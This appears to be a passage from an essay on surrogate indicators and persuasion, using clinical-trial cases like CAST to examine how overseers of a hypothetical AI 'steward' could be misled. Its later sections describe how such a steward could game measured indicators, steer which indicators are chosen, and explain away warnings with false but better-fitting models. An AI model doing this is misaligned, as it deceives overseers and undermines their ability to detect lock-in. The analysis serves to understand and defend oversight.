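If a drug prevents deaths only by lowering blood pressure, two otherwise similar patients with the same blood pressure history run the same risk of dying, even if only one took the drug. If the drug also damages the liver, the patient who took it runs a higher risk, and blood pressure is no longer a valid surrogate for survival. Prentice also requires that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome.

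The condition is hard to meet even in favourable cases. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill. It also has to be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

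A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Prentice thinks blood pressure might be an adequate surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might help to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a pill with the same aim. An indicator that worked well for judging government ministries might therefore fail for an AI steward that does different things.

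Checking the condition directly requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome in the same people, and even then the answer can be imprecise. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug, to estimate how much the drug affected patients' thinking and memory through amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The drug had shown no benefit, and they found little sign of an effect through amyloid. But the width of their confidence intervals varied by a factor of up to 17 across reasonable choices of measures and adjustments.

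### Four ways a surrogate fails

Seven years after Prentice's paper, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, reviewed many drugs that had improved a surrogate without helping patients as expected. They distinguished four possible reasons:

- The surrogate accompanies the disease but does not help to cause the outcome. Many smokers with lung cancer have yellow fingers, but bleaching their fingers would not prevent cancer.
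- The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works in a way that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect. A useful drug may then look useless.
- The treatment affects the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease, such as an unexpected toxic effect.

Fleming and DeMets consider the unrelated mechanisms the most important of these. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A fall in cholesterol was therefore not enough to show whether a treatment reduced overall deaths.

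A treatment can also interfere with the measurement. Fleming and DeMets discuss a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that used cancer found by biopsy as the surrogate. The drug affects the blood marker that doctors use to decide whom to biopsy, and it shrinks the prostate, which may change how often a biopsy gives a false result. So a difference in cancers found might partly reflect how doctors looked for them.

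### The CAST heart-drug trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the lower chambers of the heart. According to Fleming and DeMets, these extra beats are associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart problems. The US Food and Drug Administration approved encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which suppress the extra beats, for people with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although nobody had tested in a trial whether they prevented deaths.

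The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. They had recently had a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the official summary, explains that patients could continue only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

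The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had passed the first stage and entered the comparison by the end of March 1989. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient whose survival the trial compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

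| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine, but stopped that part early too because too many patients on the drug were dying.

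The harm would have been very hard to see without a placebo group. At these rates, a doctor treating 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. Other signs would not have helped much, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The investigators also could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

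### The surrogate paradox

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines a surrogate paradox as a case where three things are true on average: the treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate improves the outcome, and the treatment makes the outcome worse. CAST fits this definition only if suppressing the extra beats is good for patients in itself, which the trial did not establish.

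In the simplest case, a treatment improves the surrogate by *a*, each unit of that improvement improves the outcome by *b*, and the treatment also affects the outcome by *g* through other routes. Its total effect is *ab* + *g*. Even when *a* and *b* are both positive, the total is negative if *g* is below −*ab*. For example, a drug that prevents ten deaths per thousand patients by lowering blood pressure but causes fifteen by damaging the liver increases deaths by five per thousand.

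The paradox can also arise without a side effect, because an average doesn't show who gained and who lost. Suppose a training programme raises the skill of 90% of a country's power engineers by 2 points and lowers the skill of the other 10% by 8 points, perhaps because it moved their best teachers elsewhere. Average skill rises by 1 point. But if the 10% run the one plant whose failure would black out the country, and skill hardly matters at the other plants, a blackout has become more likely.

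*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* offers conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox and that researchers can check against observed data. Other statisticians have tried to estimate how likely the paradox is, but their methods rely on strong modelling assumptions, such as linear and additive effects, according to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026). Medical researchers can compare such estimates with trials that counted deaths, whereas overseers who fear a permanent lock-in have no completed cases to use for comparison.

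In everyday use, reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run thousands of experiments a year, each showing a change to randomly chosen users, and usually have to judge the change's lasting effect from a few days or weeks of data. Most participants thought the early and late effects nearly always pointed in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision the company would have made after two weeks matched the one it would have made after two months 95% of the time.

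They also describe some clear exceptions. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that relied on one-month tests would have scrapped the filters.

The low rate of reversals is evidence against assuming that every good reading hides a problem, but it is weaker evidence about a steward. Platforms mostly test small changes to familiar products and wait months rather than decades. They also tend to end experiments with obviously bad early results, so they learn less about what follows such results. Sigerson and colleagues add that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric, may perform poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Handing much of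 a civilization to an AI system would also be a radical change, so the same problem may arise there.

### Predicting late outcomes from several early ones

Economists have tried to make surrogates more reliable by combining them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened to several surrogates, but not the long-term outcome. The other is historical and records the surrogates and the outcome, but not who received the treatment. From the historical data, the researchers estimate the average outcome for people with given surrogates *S* and background characteristics *X*:

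index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. Their estimate of the treatment's long-term effect is the average index among treated people minus the average among untreated people.

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In the historical data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but Athey and colleagues describe this calculation for linear models.

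One test of the method used a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. The test set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three sites as the historical data. An estimate based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of programme at four sites in one state.

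The method depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness means that treated and untreated people in the experiment are alike apart from the treatment, once researchers allow for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to the surrogates as a group. The treatment must affect the outcome only through them.
- Comparability means that people with the same surrogates and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the historical data.

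Athey and colleagues call comparability a strong assumption that is "rarely discussed explicitly". They also prove that the core conditions of these assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications in the two data sets the method uses. Researchers can check them only with further data, such as the Riverside results that Athey and colleagues had set aside. Using more surrogates makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unrecorded factor may still influence both the surrogates and the outcome, which distorts the historical relationship between them.

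### Why past data mislead about a new kind of agent

Comparability can fail when the available treatments change. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from advanced colorectal cancer, where researchers have used the time until the cancer grows as a surrogate for survival. When only one family of drugs was available to patients after their cancer grew, a drug's effect on the surrogate explained 98% of the variation between trials in its effect on survival. In a later, larger set of trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the growing number of effective treatments patients can receive after their cancer has grown.

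A surrogate measure can predict very well which patients will do well and still fail to predict which treatments will help. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no remaining cancer. Those patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients, a drug's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. Similarly, countries with low dependence on AI might turn out to be safer than others, even if a particular policy for reducing dependence would not make a country safer.

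People's reactions to the surrogate can further weaken its relationship to the final outcome. Buyse and colleagues note that doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have some cancer, so patients given a weaker first drug may do just as well in the end. Similarly, if overseers respond to bad readings by sending in engineers, the regions with the worst readings might become the safest.

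A new agent may also choose its actions with the indicator in mind. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 would rise, but the team would have no reason to expect the usual rise on day 60, because the old correlation came from different kinds of changes.

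### A steward that lowers the reading and raises the risk

The same failure can occur under an AI steward, as an invented example shows. Let *D* be dependence, the percentage of essential systems that people cannot run without AI. Let *C* be concentration of control, the percentage of those systems that one organization controls. The true risk is half dependence and half concentration:

R = 0.5D + 0.5C

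*R* is a score from 0 to 100, not a probability. The overseers measure only dependence. In the past, governments that automated their services bought them from the same large supplier, so dependence and concentration rose and fell together, point for point. Whenever both fell by 10 points, *R* also fell by 10. The overseers have therefore learned to expect *R* to fall by one point for every point that dependence falls.

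The steward now merges hundreds of local water and power companies into one national operator and trains the operator's staff to run the equipment by hand. The training lets people run more of the systems, so dependence falls by 10 points, but the merger raises concentration by 14 points.

| | Before the merger | What the overseers expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 50 | 40 | 40 |
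| Concentration of control | 50 | 40 | 64 |
| Risk score | 50 | 40 | 52 |

The overseers expect the merger to lower risk by 10 points, but risk rises by 2. The merger lowers dependence, which takes 5 points off the risk score, but it also raises concentration, which adds 7. This is a surrogate paradox, because the merger raises risk even though it lowers dependence and lower dependence reduces risk. It also violates Prentice's condition, because risk depends on how the country reached its level of dependence. A dependence of 40 used to go with a risk of 40, but under the steward it goes with a risk of 52.

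The overseers' mistake is easy to locate in the algebra. What they learned from history is the average risk at each level of dependence:

E[R | D] = 0.5D + 0.5 × E[C | D]

The first term describes how dependence causes harm, and it hasn't changed. The last term, the average concentration at a given level of dependence, reflects what governments used to do when they changed their level of automation. A steward with different options or aims can change that average at once. More data from the old governments would make the overseers' estimate more precise but no more accurate for the steward.

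### Deliberate choice, selection and the choice of indicators

The steward might have chosen the merger because it would improve the reading without reducing the risk. To choose it for that reason, the steward must know what the overseers measure and understand the merger's consequences better than they do. It can do this without an exact formula for the risk, as long as it foresees that the merger will concentrate control and knows that the overseers' data won't show this. It also needs a motive, such as keeping its position or gaining control over the new operator.

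A team that sends a notification every seven days does something similar with no special knowledge, and a colleague could easily spot the trick. A better modeller could find actions that are harder to recognize because there are respectable reasons for them. Overseers might learn from the plans the steward rejected. Suppose it could have trained local engineers without a merger, cutting dependence by 9 points and leaving concentration unchanged. That would have lowered the risk by 4.5, so rejecting this plan to gain one more point on the indicator would look suspicious. But overseers would see this only if they had some model of concentration themselves.

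The same merger could result from selection, without any bad intent. Suppose the steward honestly draws up twenty plans and the overseers adopt the one that lowers dependence most. Neither the steward nor the overseers needs to know anything about concentration. The steward's ability still matters, because a more capable system can offer a wider range of plans, and the chosen plan may be less like anything in the historical data.

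How much harm selection does depends on the plans available. Let *s* be the average number of points by which concentration changes, among these plans, for each one-point change in dependence. A plan that cuts dependence by 10 points then changes the risk, on average, by

−5 − 5s = −5(1 + s)

In the past *s* was 1, and the risk fell by 10. If dependence and concentration are unrelated among the steward's plans, *s* is 0 and the risk falls by only 5. Selection raises the risk only if *s* is below −1, meaning that plans that reduce dependence tend to raise concentration by more than they reduce dependence. The merger has an *s* of −1.4, which could be typical if centralizing services is the cheapest way to train people to run them.

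Measurement error adds to the disappointment. If luck accounts for half of the variation in the plans' measured effects, on average only about half of the winning plan's apparent advantage over the typical plan is real. Developers could cause the same problem by testing several versions of a steward and keeping the one with the best readings.

A steward could also influence which indicators the overseers adopt. If they ask for its advice, it might recommend measuring dependence because it already plans the merger and can predict that dependence will fall. To do this, it needs to know how its plans will affect each candidate measure, which the overseers can't work out without knowing the plans. It could then carry out the merger openly and report every figure accurately. An investigator who looked only for false data or strange policies would find nothing wrong. Unlike persuading overseers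 about what a reading means, this takes effect before there is any reading.

This can happen with or without bad intent. A steward might recommend dependence as an indicator simply because the data on it are good. Those data may be good because the steward has spent years working on the problem, in which case its recommendation favours an area where it does well. Regulators' choices of surrogate have large effects even when no AI is involved. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant a breast cancer drug accelerated approval based on the absence of remaining cancer at surgery, even though this result is only weakly related to long-term benefit across trials. It still requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

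### Adding a second indicator

One remedy is to use several indicators drawn from different theories, because one action is less likely to improve them all while the risk rises. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges an advertisement only by how many people click on it, which makes clickbait look successful. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would probably reduce the error, since people tricked by a headline tend to leave. Athey and colleagues expect that using several tests would similarly reduce teaching to the test.

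In the merger example, suppose the overseers also measure concentration directly. They see that dependence has fallen from 50 to 40 and that concentration has risen from 50 to 64. If they know that each accounts for half of the risk, this one extra indicator is enough for them to calculate the correct score of 52 and object to the merger.

But the overseers can't learn these weights from history. Because dependence and concentration always moved together, any pair of weights that adds up to 100% fits the old data perfectly. Pairs that agree about every past case disagree about the merger:

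| Weight on dependence | Weight on concentration | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | +8 |
| 50% | 50% | +2 |
| 75% | 25% | −4 |

Overseers who put more than about 58% of the weight on dependence would still expect the merger to make people safer. To choose the weights, they need a causal theory of lock-in, and those theories are still disputed. They could avoid weights by refusing any plan that makes either indicator clearly worse. That rule would block the merger, but it would also block a plan that cut dependence by 20 points and raised concentration by 3, even though that plan would lower the risk by 8.5.

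The second indicator must also capture most of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the national operator runs some of its plants through subsidiaries with different names, so the official figures show concentration rising by only 7 points. Even with the right weights, the overseers would calculate a change of −5 + 3.5 = −1.5 and approve the merger. They would get the direction right only if the figures showed more than 10 of the 14 points.

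A new indicator based on the same theory as the old one would add nothing. The overseers might measure how many hours people need to restore the power supply without AI. The merger would improve that figure too, since the new operator trains its staff to do this, and two good readings would make the overseers more confident in a false conclusion. In CAST, doctors who had also tracked fainting and heart failure as warning signs would have learned nothing about the extra deaths.

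Using several well-chosen indicators should help most against unintended selection, because nobody is searching for risks that all of them miss. It helps less against a steward that searches deliberately. If each of ten indicators improved under half of all possible plans, independently of the others, only about one plan in a thousand would improve them all. But a steward that could examine a million plans would still have nearly a thousand to choose from, and it could look among them for one that raised the risk in a way nobody measured. Having ten indicators is even less reassuring if the steward helped choose them, so overseers have good reason to take some from its critics.

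Larger sets of indicators are also harder to understand. The experts in the study by Sigerson and colleagues generally preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones, partly because people lose trust in a combined score when nobody can explain why it moved. Overseers with forty indicators might have to ask the steward why half rose and half fell.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate is working. Overseers could follow this advice by keeping some regions outside the steward's control for many years and comparing them with the rest. This might expose slow harms, such as a loss of engineering skill, in time to act. It would be less useful against lock-in, because an organization powerful enough to entrench itself across the rest of the world could probably take over the comparison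 regions too.

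## How a better modeller can explain a warning away

In the earlier example with two models, the steward's argument led the overseers to cut their estimate of the risk from 11% to 3.8%. They might have been right to cut it if the steward had brought new evidence. But the steward could have achieved the same result without new evidence, by explaining the warning away. Explaining a warning away means offering another cause for it, which lowers someone's belief that it signals danger.

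Explaining a warning away is one use of model persuasion, which means changing people's beliefs by offering a new interpretation of data they already have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents a mathematical theory of model persuasion, with examples from finance, law and politics. Both sides see the same data in this theory, whereas in most economic theories of persuasion the persuader knows something the listeners do not. Publishing every indicator reading would therefore not protect the overseers.

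### The explanation that fits best

The listener in the theory starts with one model and hears another from a persuader. A model states how probable each possible set of data would be in each possible state of the world. The listener works out how probable the actual data were under each model:

P(data | model) = Σ P(data | state, model) × P(state)

The sum runs over all possible states and gives the model's fit. P(state) is how likely the listener thought each state was before seeing the data. The listener adopts whichever model fits better and uses only that model to make predictions.

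Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The same numbers work for an invented case about stewardship. Once a year, overseers disconnect the steward from a region for a week to see whether people can run its essential services by themselves. People failed the first two drills and passed the next three. Suppose that the chance of failure, *q*, has really been the same all along. The overseers assume this too, but they do not know *q*, and they began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The fit of their model is

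∫₀¹ q²(1 − q)³ dq = 1/60

With this starting point, the chance that the next drill fails is (failures + 1)/(drills + 2), which is 3/7, or about 43%.

The steward now points out that the region changed its emergency training after the second drill, and argues that only the last three drills matter. On this account there was one unknown chance of failure before the change and another after it, so the fit is

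∫₀¹ q² dq × ∫₀¹ (1 − q)³ dq = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

If only the last three drills count, the chance of another failure is 1/5, or 20%. The steward's model is false, but it fits the results five times better than the true one, so the listener in the theory adopts it. The predicted chance of failure falls by more than half, although the steward has not hidden or altered any result.

The false model fits better because the steward chose the date of the change after seeing the results. A constant chance of failure often produces runs of good and bad luck, and somebody looking back can usually find an event near the point where the luck changed.

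Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can judge explanations but cannot invent them, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical reason for this difference. In his model, a persuader looks for a selection of facts that would raise a listener's belief in a claim above a chosen level. Thirty facts allow more than a billion selections. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly but, most computer scientists believe, no method can always find one quickly.

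The result describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. Still, it suggests why a steward with more computing power and better models would have an advantage even if the overseers could follow every step of its argument. They could confirm that the chosen facts support the claim and still not know whether another selection, which they had not thought of, supports the opposite.

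### Why a warning is easy to dismiss

A persuader cannot make listeners believe just anything. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new belief in a state is

P(state | data, model) = P(data | state, model) × P(state) / P(data | model)

The first term on the right is at most 1, so the new belief cannot exceed the old belief divided by the model's fit. The persuader's model must fit the data at least as well as the listener's. The highest belief the persuader can produce is therefore the old belief divided by the fit of the listener's model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this a trade-off between fit and movement. A model that makes the data unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change their mind.

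This trade-off helps a steward that wants its overseers to keep their current beliefs. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a region is robust. In their model, robust regions fail 25% of drills and fragile ones fail 75%. The region then fails a drill. Their model gave that result a probability of 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 35%, and it should lower their belief that the region is robust to 57%. The steward replies that half of all drills fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as bad weather. Its model gives the failure a probability of 50%, higher than the 35% from the overseers' model. If drill results don't depend on robustness, the overseers have no reason to move from 80%.

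Suspicious overseers would be much harder to reassure. If they had started with only a 20% belief that the region was robust, the failed drill would have had a 65% probability under their model. The steward could then raise their belief to at most 0.2/0.65, or 31%, whatever explanation it offered. The theory implies that a steward with a good reputation can dismiss a warning more easily than one that people already distrust.

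A long record does not necessarily help overseers resist persuasion. Any particular sequence of a hundred results is very improbable under a realistic model, so a persuader has many ways to offer a model that fits them better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if listeners will consider any interpretation of certain data, a persuader with enough of that data can lead them to any belief that their other evidence does not rule out. Adding data that everyone interprets correctly has the opposite effect and eventually makes persuasion impossible. A few plain results, such as whether the hospitals kept their power during a drill, may therefore be more useful to overseers than many readings that experts can interpret in different ways.

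### Honest critics and rival persuaders

Telling the overseers the truth may not remove the steward's advantage. In the example of the five drills, the overseers already held the true model and gave it up because the false one fitted better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that having to compete with the truth often does little to constrain a persuader, especially when the data are very random. If the overseers were willing to consider any model, and not only ones with a change of date, the steward could bring their estimate of the chance of another failure below 1%.

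A critic can protect the overseers' estimate better with a false model than with the true one. Suppose the critic only wants the overseers to reach the correct estimate of 43%. One false model produces that estimate and fits the five results 29 times better than the true model does. If the critic offers it, the steward can push the estimate no lower than 24%. This finding is uncomfortable for honest experts, who feel obliged to admit that some of the variation is noise. Using a false model is also a poor strategy for anyone who has to monitor a steward for decades, because it protects one estimate but leaves the overseers with the wrong model for the next.

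Adding a second persuader with the opposite aim doesn't reveal the truth either. Suppose a rival adviser wants the overseers to expect failure, and the overseers will consider any model. Whenever one adviser offers a model that moves their belief in the desired direction, the other can offer one that fits the results better and moves their belief less. The contest ends with a model in which the five results were certain whether or not the region was robust. No model can fit better, but results that were certain either way are not evidence about the region, so the overseers return to their initial 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why people hold so stubbornly to their views on subjects such as climate change. If listeners consider only a limited range of models, the competition cancels only part of the evidence's effect.

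A draw of this kind favours whichever side the overseers agreed with at the start. If they trusted the steward before the argument, they will still trust it afterwards, and a real warning will have no effect. A debate between two AI systems would have the same weakness if the overseers judged it only by how well each side's explanation fits the evidence.

Overseers would gain more protection by requiring the steward to give everyone the same explanation. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two investors to buy into a fund and must convince each that it is more likely good than bad. Pat starts with a 20% belief that the fund is good. Oscar starts with 40%, but he thinks past returns are uninformative about quality. The broker could persuade either of them in private. When both hear the same explanation, the broker fails, because Oscar's own model already fits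 well, and any model that fits well enough to win him over raises Pat's belief to only 38%. A steward that spoke to each member of a committee separately would avoid this problem. A committee of people who think alike would also lose most of the protection, because it comes from the members' differences.

### Charging for flexibility

The listeners in this theory judge models only by fit and ignore how plausible a model was before the results came in, a weakness that overseers could correct. Schwartzstein and Sunderam make this assumption deliberately, because people who depend on others for their models have had no chance to form a view of them in advance. They mention in a footnote that the theory could give listeners such a view, for example one that counts against complicated models.

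In the case of the drills, suppose the overseers decide beforehand that there is a 90% chance that nothing important will change. They divide the other 10% equally among the four dates at which something could change, which are after the first, second, third or fourth drill. The steward's explanation now starts with only 2.5%. Its odds against the model with no change are

(0.025 × 1/12) : (0.9 × 1/60) ≈ 1 : 7

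The steward's model still fits five times better, but that is not enough to make up for starting 36 times less likely. The full calculation covers all five models:

| Model | Belief before the drills | Fit | Belief after the drills | Chance the next drill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 1/60 | 80% | 43% |
| Change after drill 1 | 2.5% | 1/40 | 3% | 33% |
| Change after drill 2 | 2.5% | 1/12 | 11% | 20% |
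| Change after drill 3 | 2.5% | 1/36 | 4% | 25% |
| Change after drill 4 | 2.5% | 1/60 | 2% | 33% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the overseers' beliefs after the drills, gives a 39% chance that the next drill fails. The overseers took the steward's explanation seriously, but it changed their estimate by only four percentage points.

The table also shows how much the steward gained by choosing the date after seeing the results. If it had claimed only that something changed at one of the four dates, without saying which, its fit would have been the average of the four, about 1/26, which is a little over twice as good as the fit of the model with no change. The rest of the fivefold advantage came from that choice.

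This defence depends on how common real changes are. If the overseers had started with a 50% belief in no change, the steward's explanation would have come out slightly ahead. The defence also delays acceptance of a true explanation. Suppose the new training worked and people passed every drill from then on. If the overseers started with a 90% belief in no change, the steward's model would overtake the no-change model only after 13 passes in a row, ten years later than in the example.

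The number of explanations the steward could have offered also matters. If the overseers divide their 10% among *K* explanations instead of four, the steward's chosen one must fit 9*K* times better than the model with no change to beat it. Overseers can count four possible dates, but they can't count all the excuses available to a system that understands the region better than they do, so they may set *K* too low and require too little improvement in fit. With hundreds of readings instead of five drills, an explanation designed around the details could fit thousands of times better than an honest one and win even if *K* is large.

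Blanket suspicion is a cruder defence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider listeners who require an explanation to fit the data better when the persuader's interests differ from their own. These listeners tend to respond less to all data, including data that should change their minds, so their scepticism may backfire.

Waiting for more results also helps, though it can take a long time. For the business book *Good to Great*, Jim Collins looked for what 11 companies had in common after they had beaten the stock market for 15 years following a period of ordinary results. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a model in which the companies' prospects had changed fitted Collins's data eight times better than one in which the companies had just been lucky. In the nearly two decades after the book came out, the same companies did slightly worse than average, and with those years included,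 the luck model fits better. The book was still among the five best-selling business books of 2016–17.

### What complete data would protect

Overseers might hope to do better by demanding more of an explanation than a good fit to the data. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies listeners who know the exact statistical relationships among all the variables they have heard of, as if they had unlimited data. The persuader can't falsify anything, but can choose which other variables to mention and propose a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Naive listeners accept any diagram that the data don't contradict, while sophisticated listeners accept a causal claim only if it holds in every diagram consistent with the data.

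Even sophisticated listeners can come to believe in a false cause. In one of Burkovskaya and Starkov's examples, people with more ability and better social skills tend to take an MBA and to earn more, but the degree itself adds nothing to their pay. Experience also raises pay but is unrelated to who takes the degree. A business school draws attention to experience. Employees can see that, overall, people with and without MBAs are equally experienced. Among people on the same pay, however, those with less experience are more likely to have an MBA, because their ability and social skills must be making up the difference. If employees consider only the degree, pay and experience, the only causal diagram that fits this pattern has the degree raising pay. The school can therefore mislead them by mentioning experience, even though experience does affect pay.

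Burkovskaya and Starkov show that one or two variables are often enough to establish a link, if suitable ones exist. Dispelling a false link can take far more. Suppose an employer wants to convince staff that an MBA does not raise pay. Telling them about ability alone will not work, because people with MBAs still earn more than equally able people without one. The employer has to disclose social skills too, and in general every common cause that keeps the two things correlated.

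A steward could use this difference to explain away a warning. Suppose it runs a maintenance programme mainly in rich regions with new equipment, which would have few blackouts without it. Critics warn that the programme does nothing to prevent blackouts. The steward points out that mild weather also reduces blackouts and is just as common in regions without the programme. As in the MBA example, the data then seem to prove that the programme works. To show otherwise, the critics would have to identify regional wealth, new equipment and anything else that affects both where the programme runs and how often the power fails.

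The listeners in this theory never suspect that an unmentioned variable might be involved. Overseers who did would see that a hidden common cause could also explain the pattern, and would be harder to fool. But Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that hidden causes can explain any data. A steward could therefore appeal to hidden causes as easily as its critics could.

Burkovskaya and Starkov also prove that disclosing true data cannot refute a listener's warning theory if the theory has no false links, even if it leaves out many details. They call a link false if the first thing does not influence the second, even indirectly. Sophisticated listeners also cannot come to believe that a real causal link runs backwards. So if automation does erode people's skills, a steward could never prove that the loss of skill came first and led regions to automate, no matter how many other variables it mentioned.

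Naive listeners have less protection, because a persuader can attack a mistake elsewhere in their theory. Suppose overseers are right that automation erodes skills but wrong that it makes engineers resign. If the steward refutes the claim about resignations with good data, naive overseers throw out the whole theory. They may then accept a replacement in which skill shortages cause automation, if their data are consistent with either direction of causation. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this "persuasion by nitpicking". They acknowledge that listeners who dropped only the refuted link would be harder to persuade.

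They also find an advantage in speaking first. In the MBA example, the employer could act before the business school and draw attention to a lottery for scholarships. The data would then seem to prove that high earners choose to take MBAs, which is also false. If the school later mentioned experience, no diagram of the variables disclosed so far would fit all the data, so the school could not offer an explanation of its own. By contrast, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests an advantage in speaking last, since a later persuader can keep offering explanations that fit the data better. If the overseers keep a theory until somebody refutes it, a regulator has good reason to publish the known common causes before the steward offers its account.

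A correct theory is protected only if people know the full distribution of the data, meaning how often every combination of readings and outcomes occurs. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume this to set aside the ordinary problems of statistics, and add that people's theories may be easier to refute when data are limited. Data on rare, long-run harms are far from complete because there are so few past cases. If no society has yet collapsed under an AI steward, the outcome has been the same in every case so far, so it is not correlated with anything.

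The protection is therefore stronger for some parts of a warning theory than for others. Overseers could collect data from thousands of power stations on whether automation erodes skills, and a steward would find it hard to talk them out of a clear result. They could not collect such data on whether lost skills will one day turn a crisis into a catastrophe. There they would again have to compare how well different explanations fit a few cases, and the steward would probably be better at producing such explanations.

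### How people choose between explanations

Experiments suggest that people often do judge explanations by fit. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, paired advisers with investors, who looked at ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, but investors did not know when. Investors had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent a story that gave the date of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. Investors normally did not know which kind of adviser they had.

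One of Barron and Fries's illustrations closely resembles the case of the drills. The chief executive changed after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wanted a high estimate could move the change back to year 3 and claim the chance of success had risen from 33% to 72%. The new date would credit the current chief executive with some of their predecessor's successes.

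Such stories changed investors' estimates even when advisers had seen only the same ten results and the investors knew this. When Barron and Fries experimentally improved a story's fit, investors were more likely to believe it. Advisers seemed to expect this, since they tried to make their stories more convincing by adjusting the parts that did not affect their pay. In one part of the experiment, investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that had actually generated the results. They chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, so they did hardly better than chance.

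Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors: disclosing how the adviser earned money, giving investors a nudge, and giving them some private information. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition worked better, because advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival story with a better fit. This agrees with the theory's prediction that a good rival limits how far a persuader can move people.

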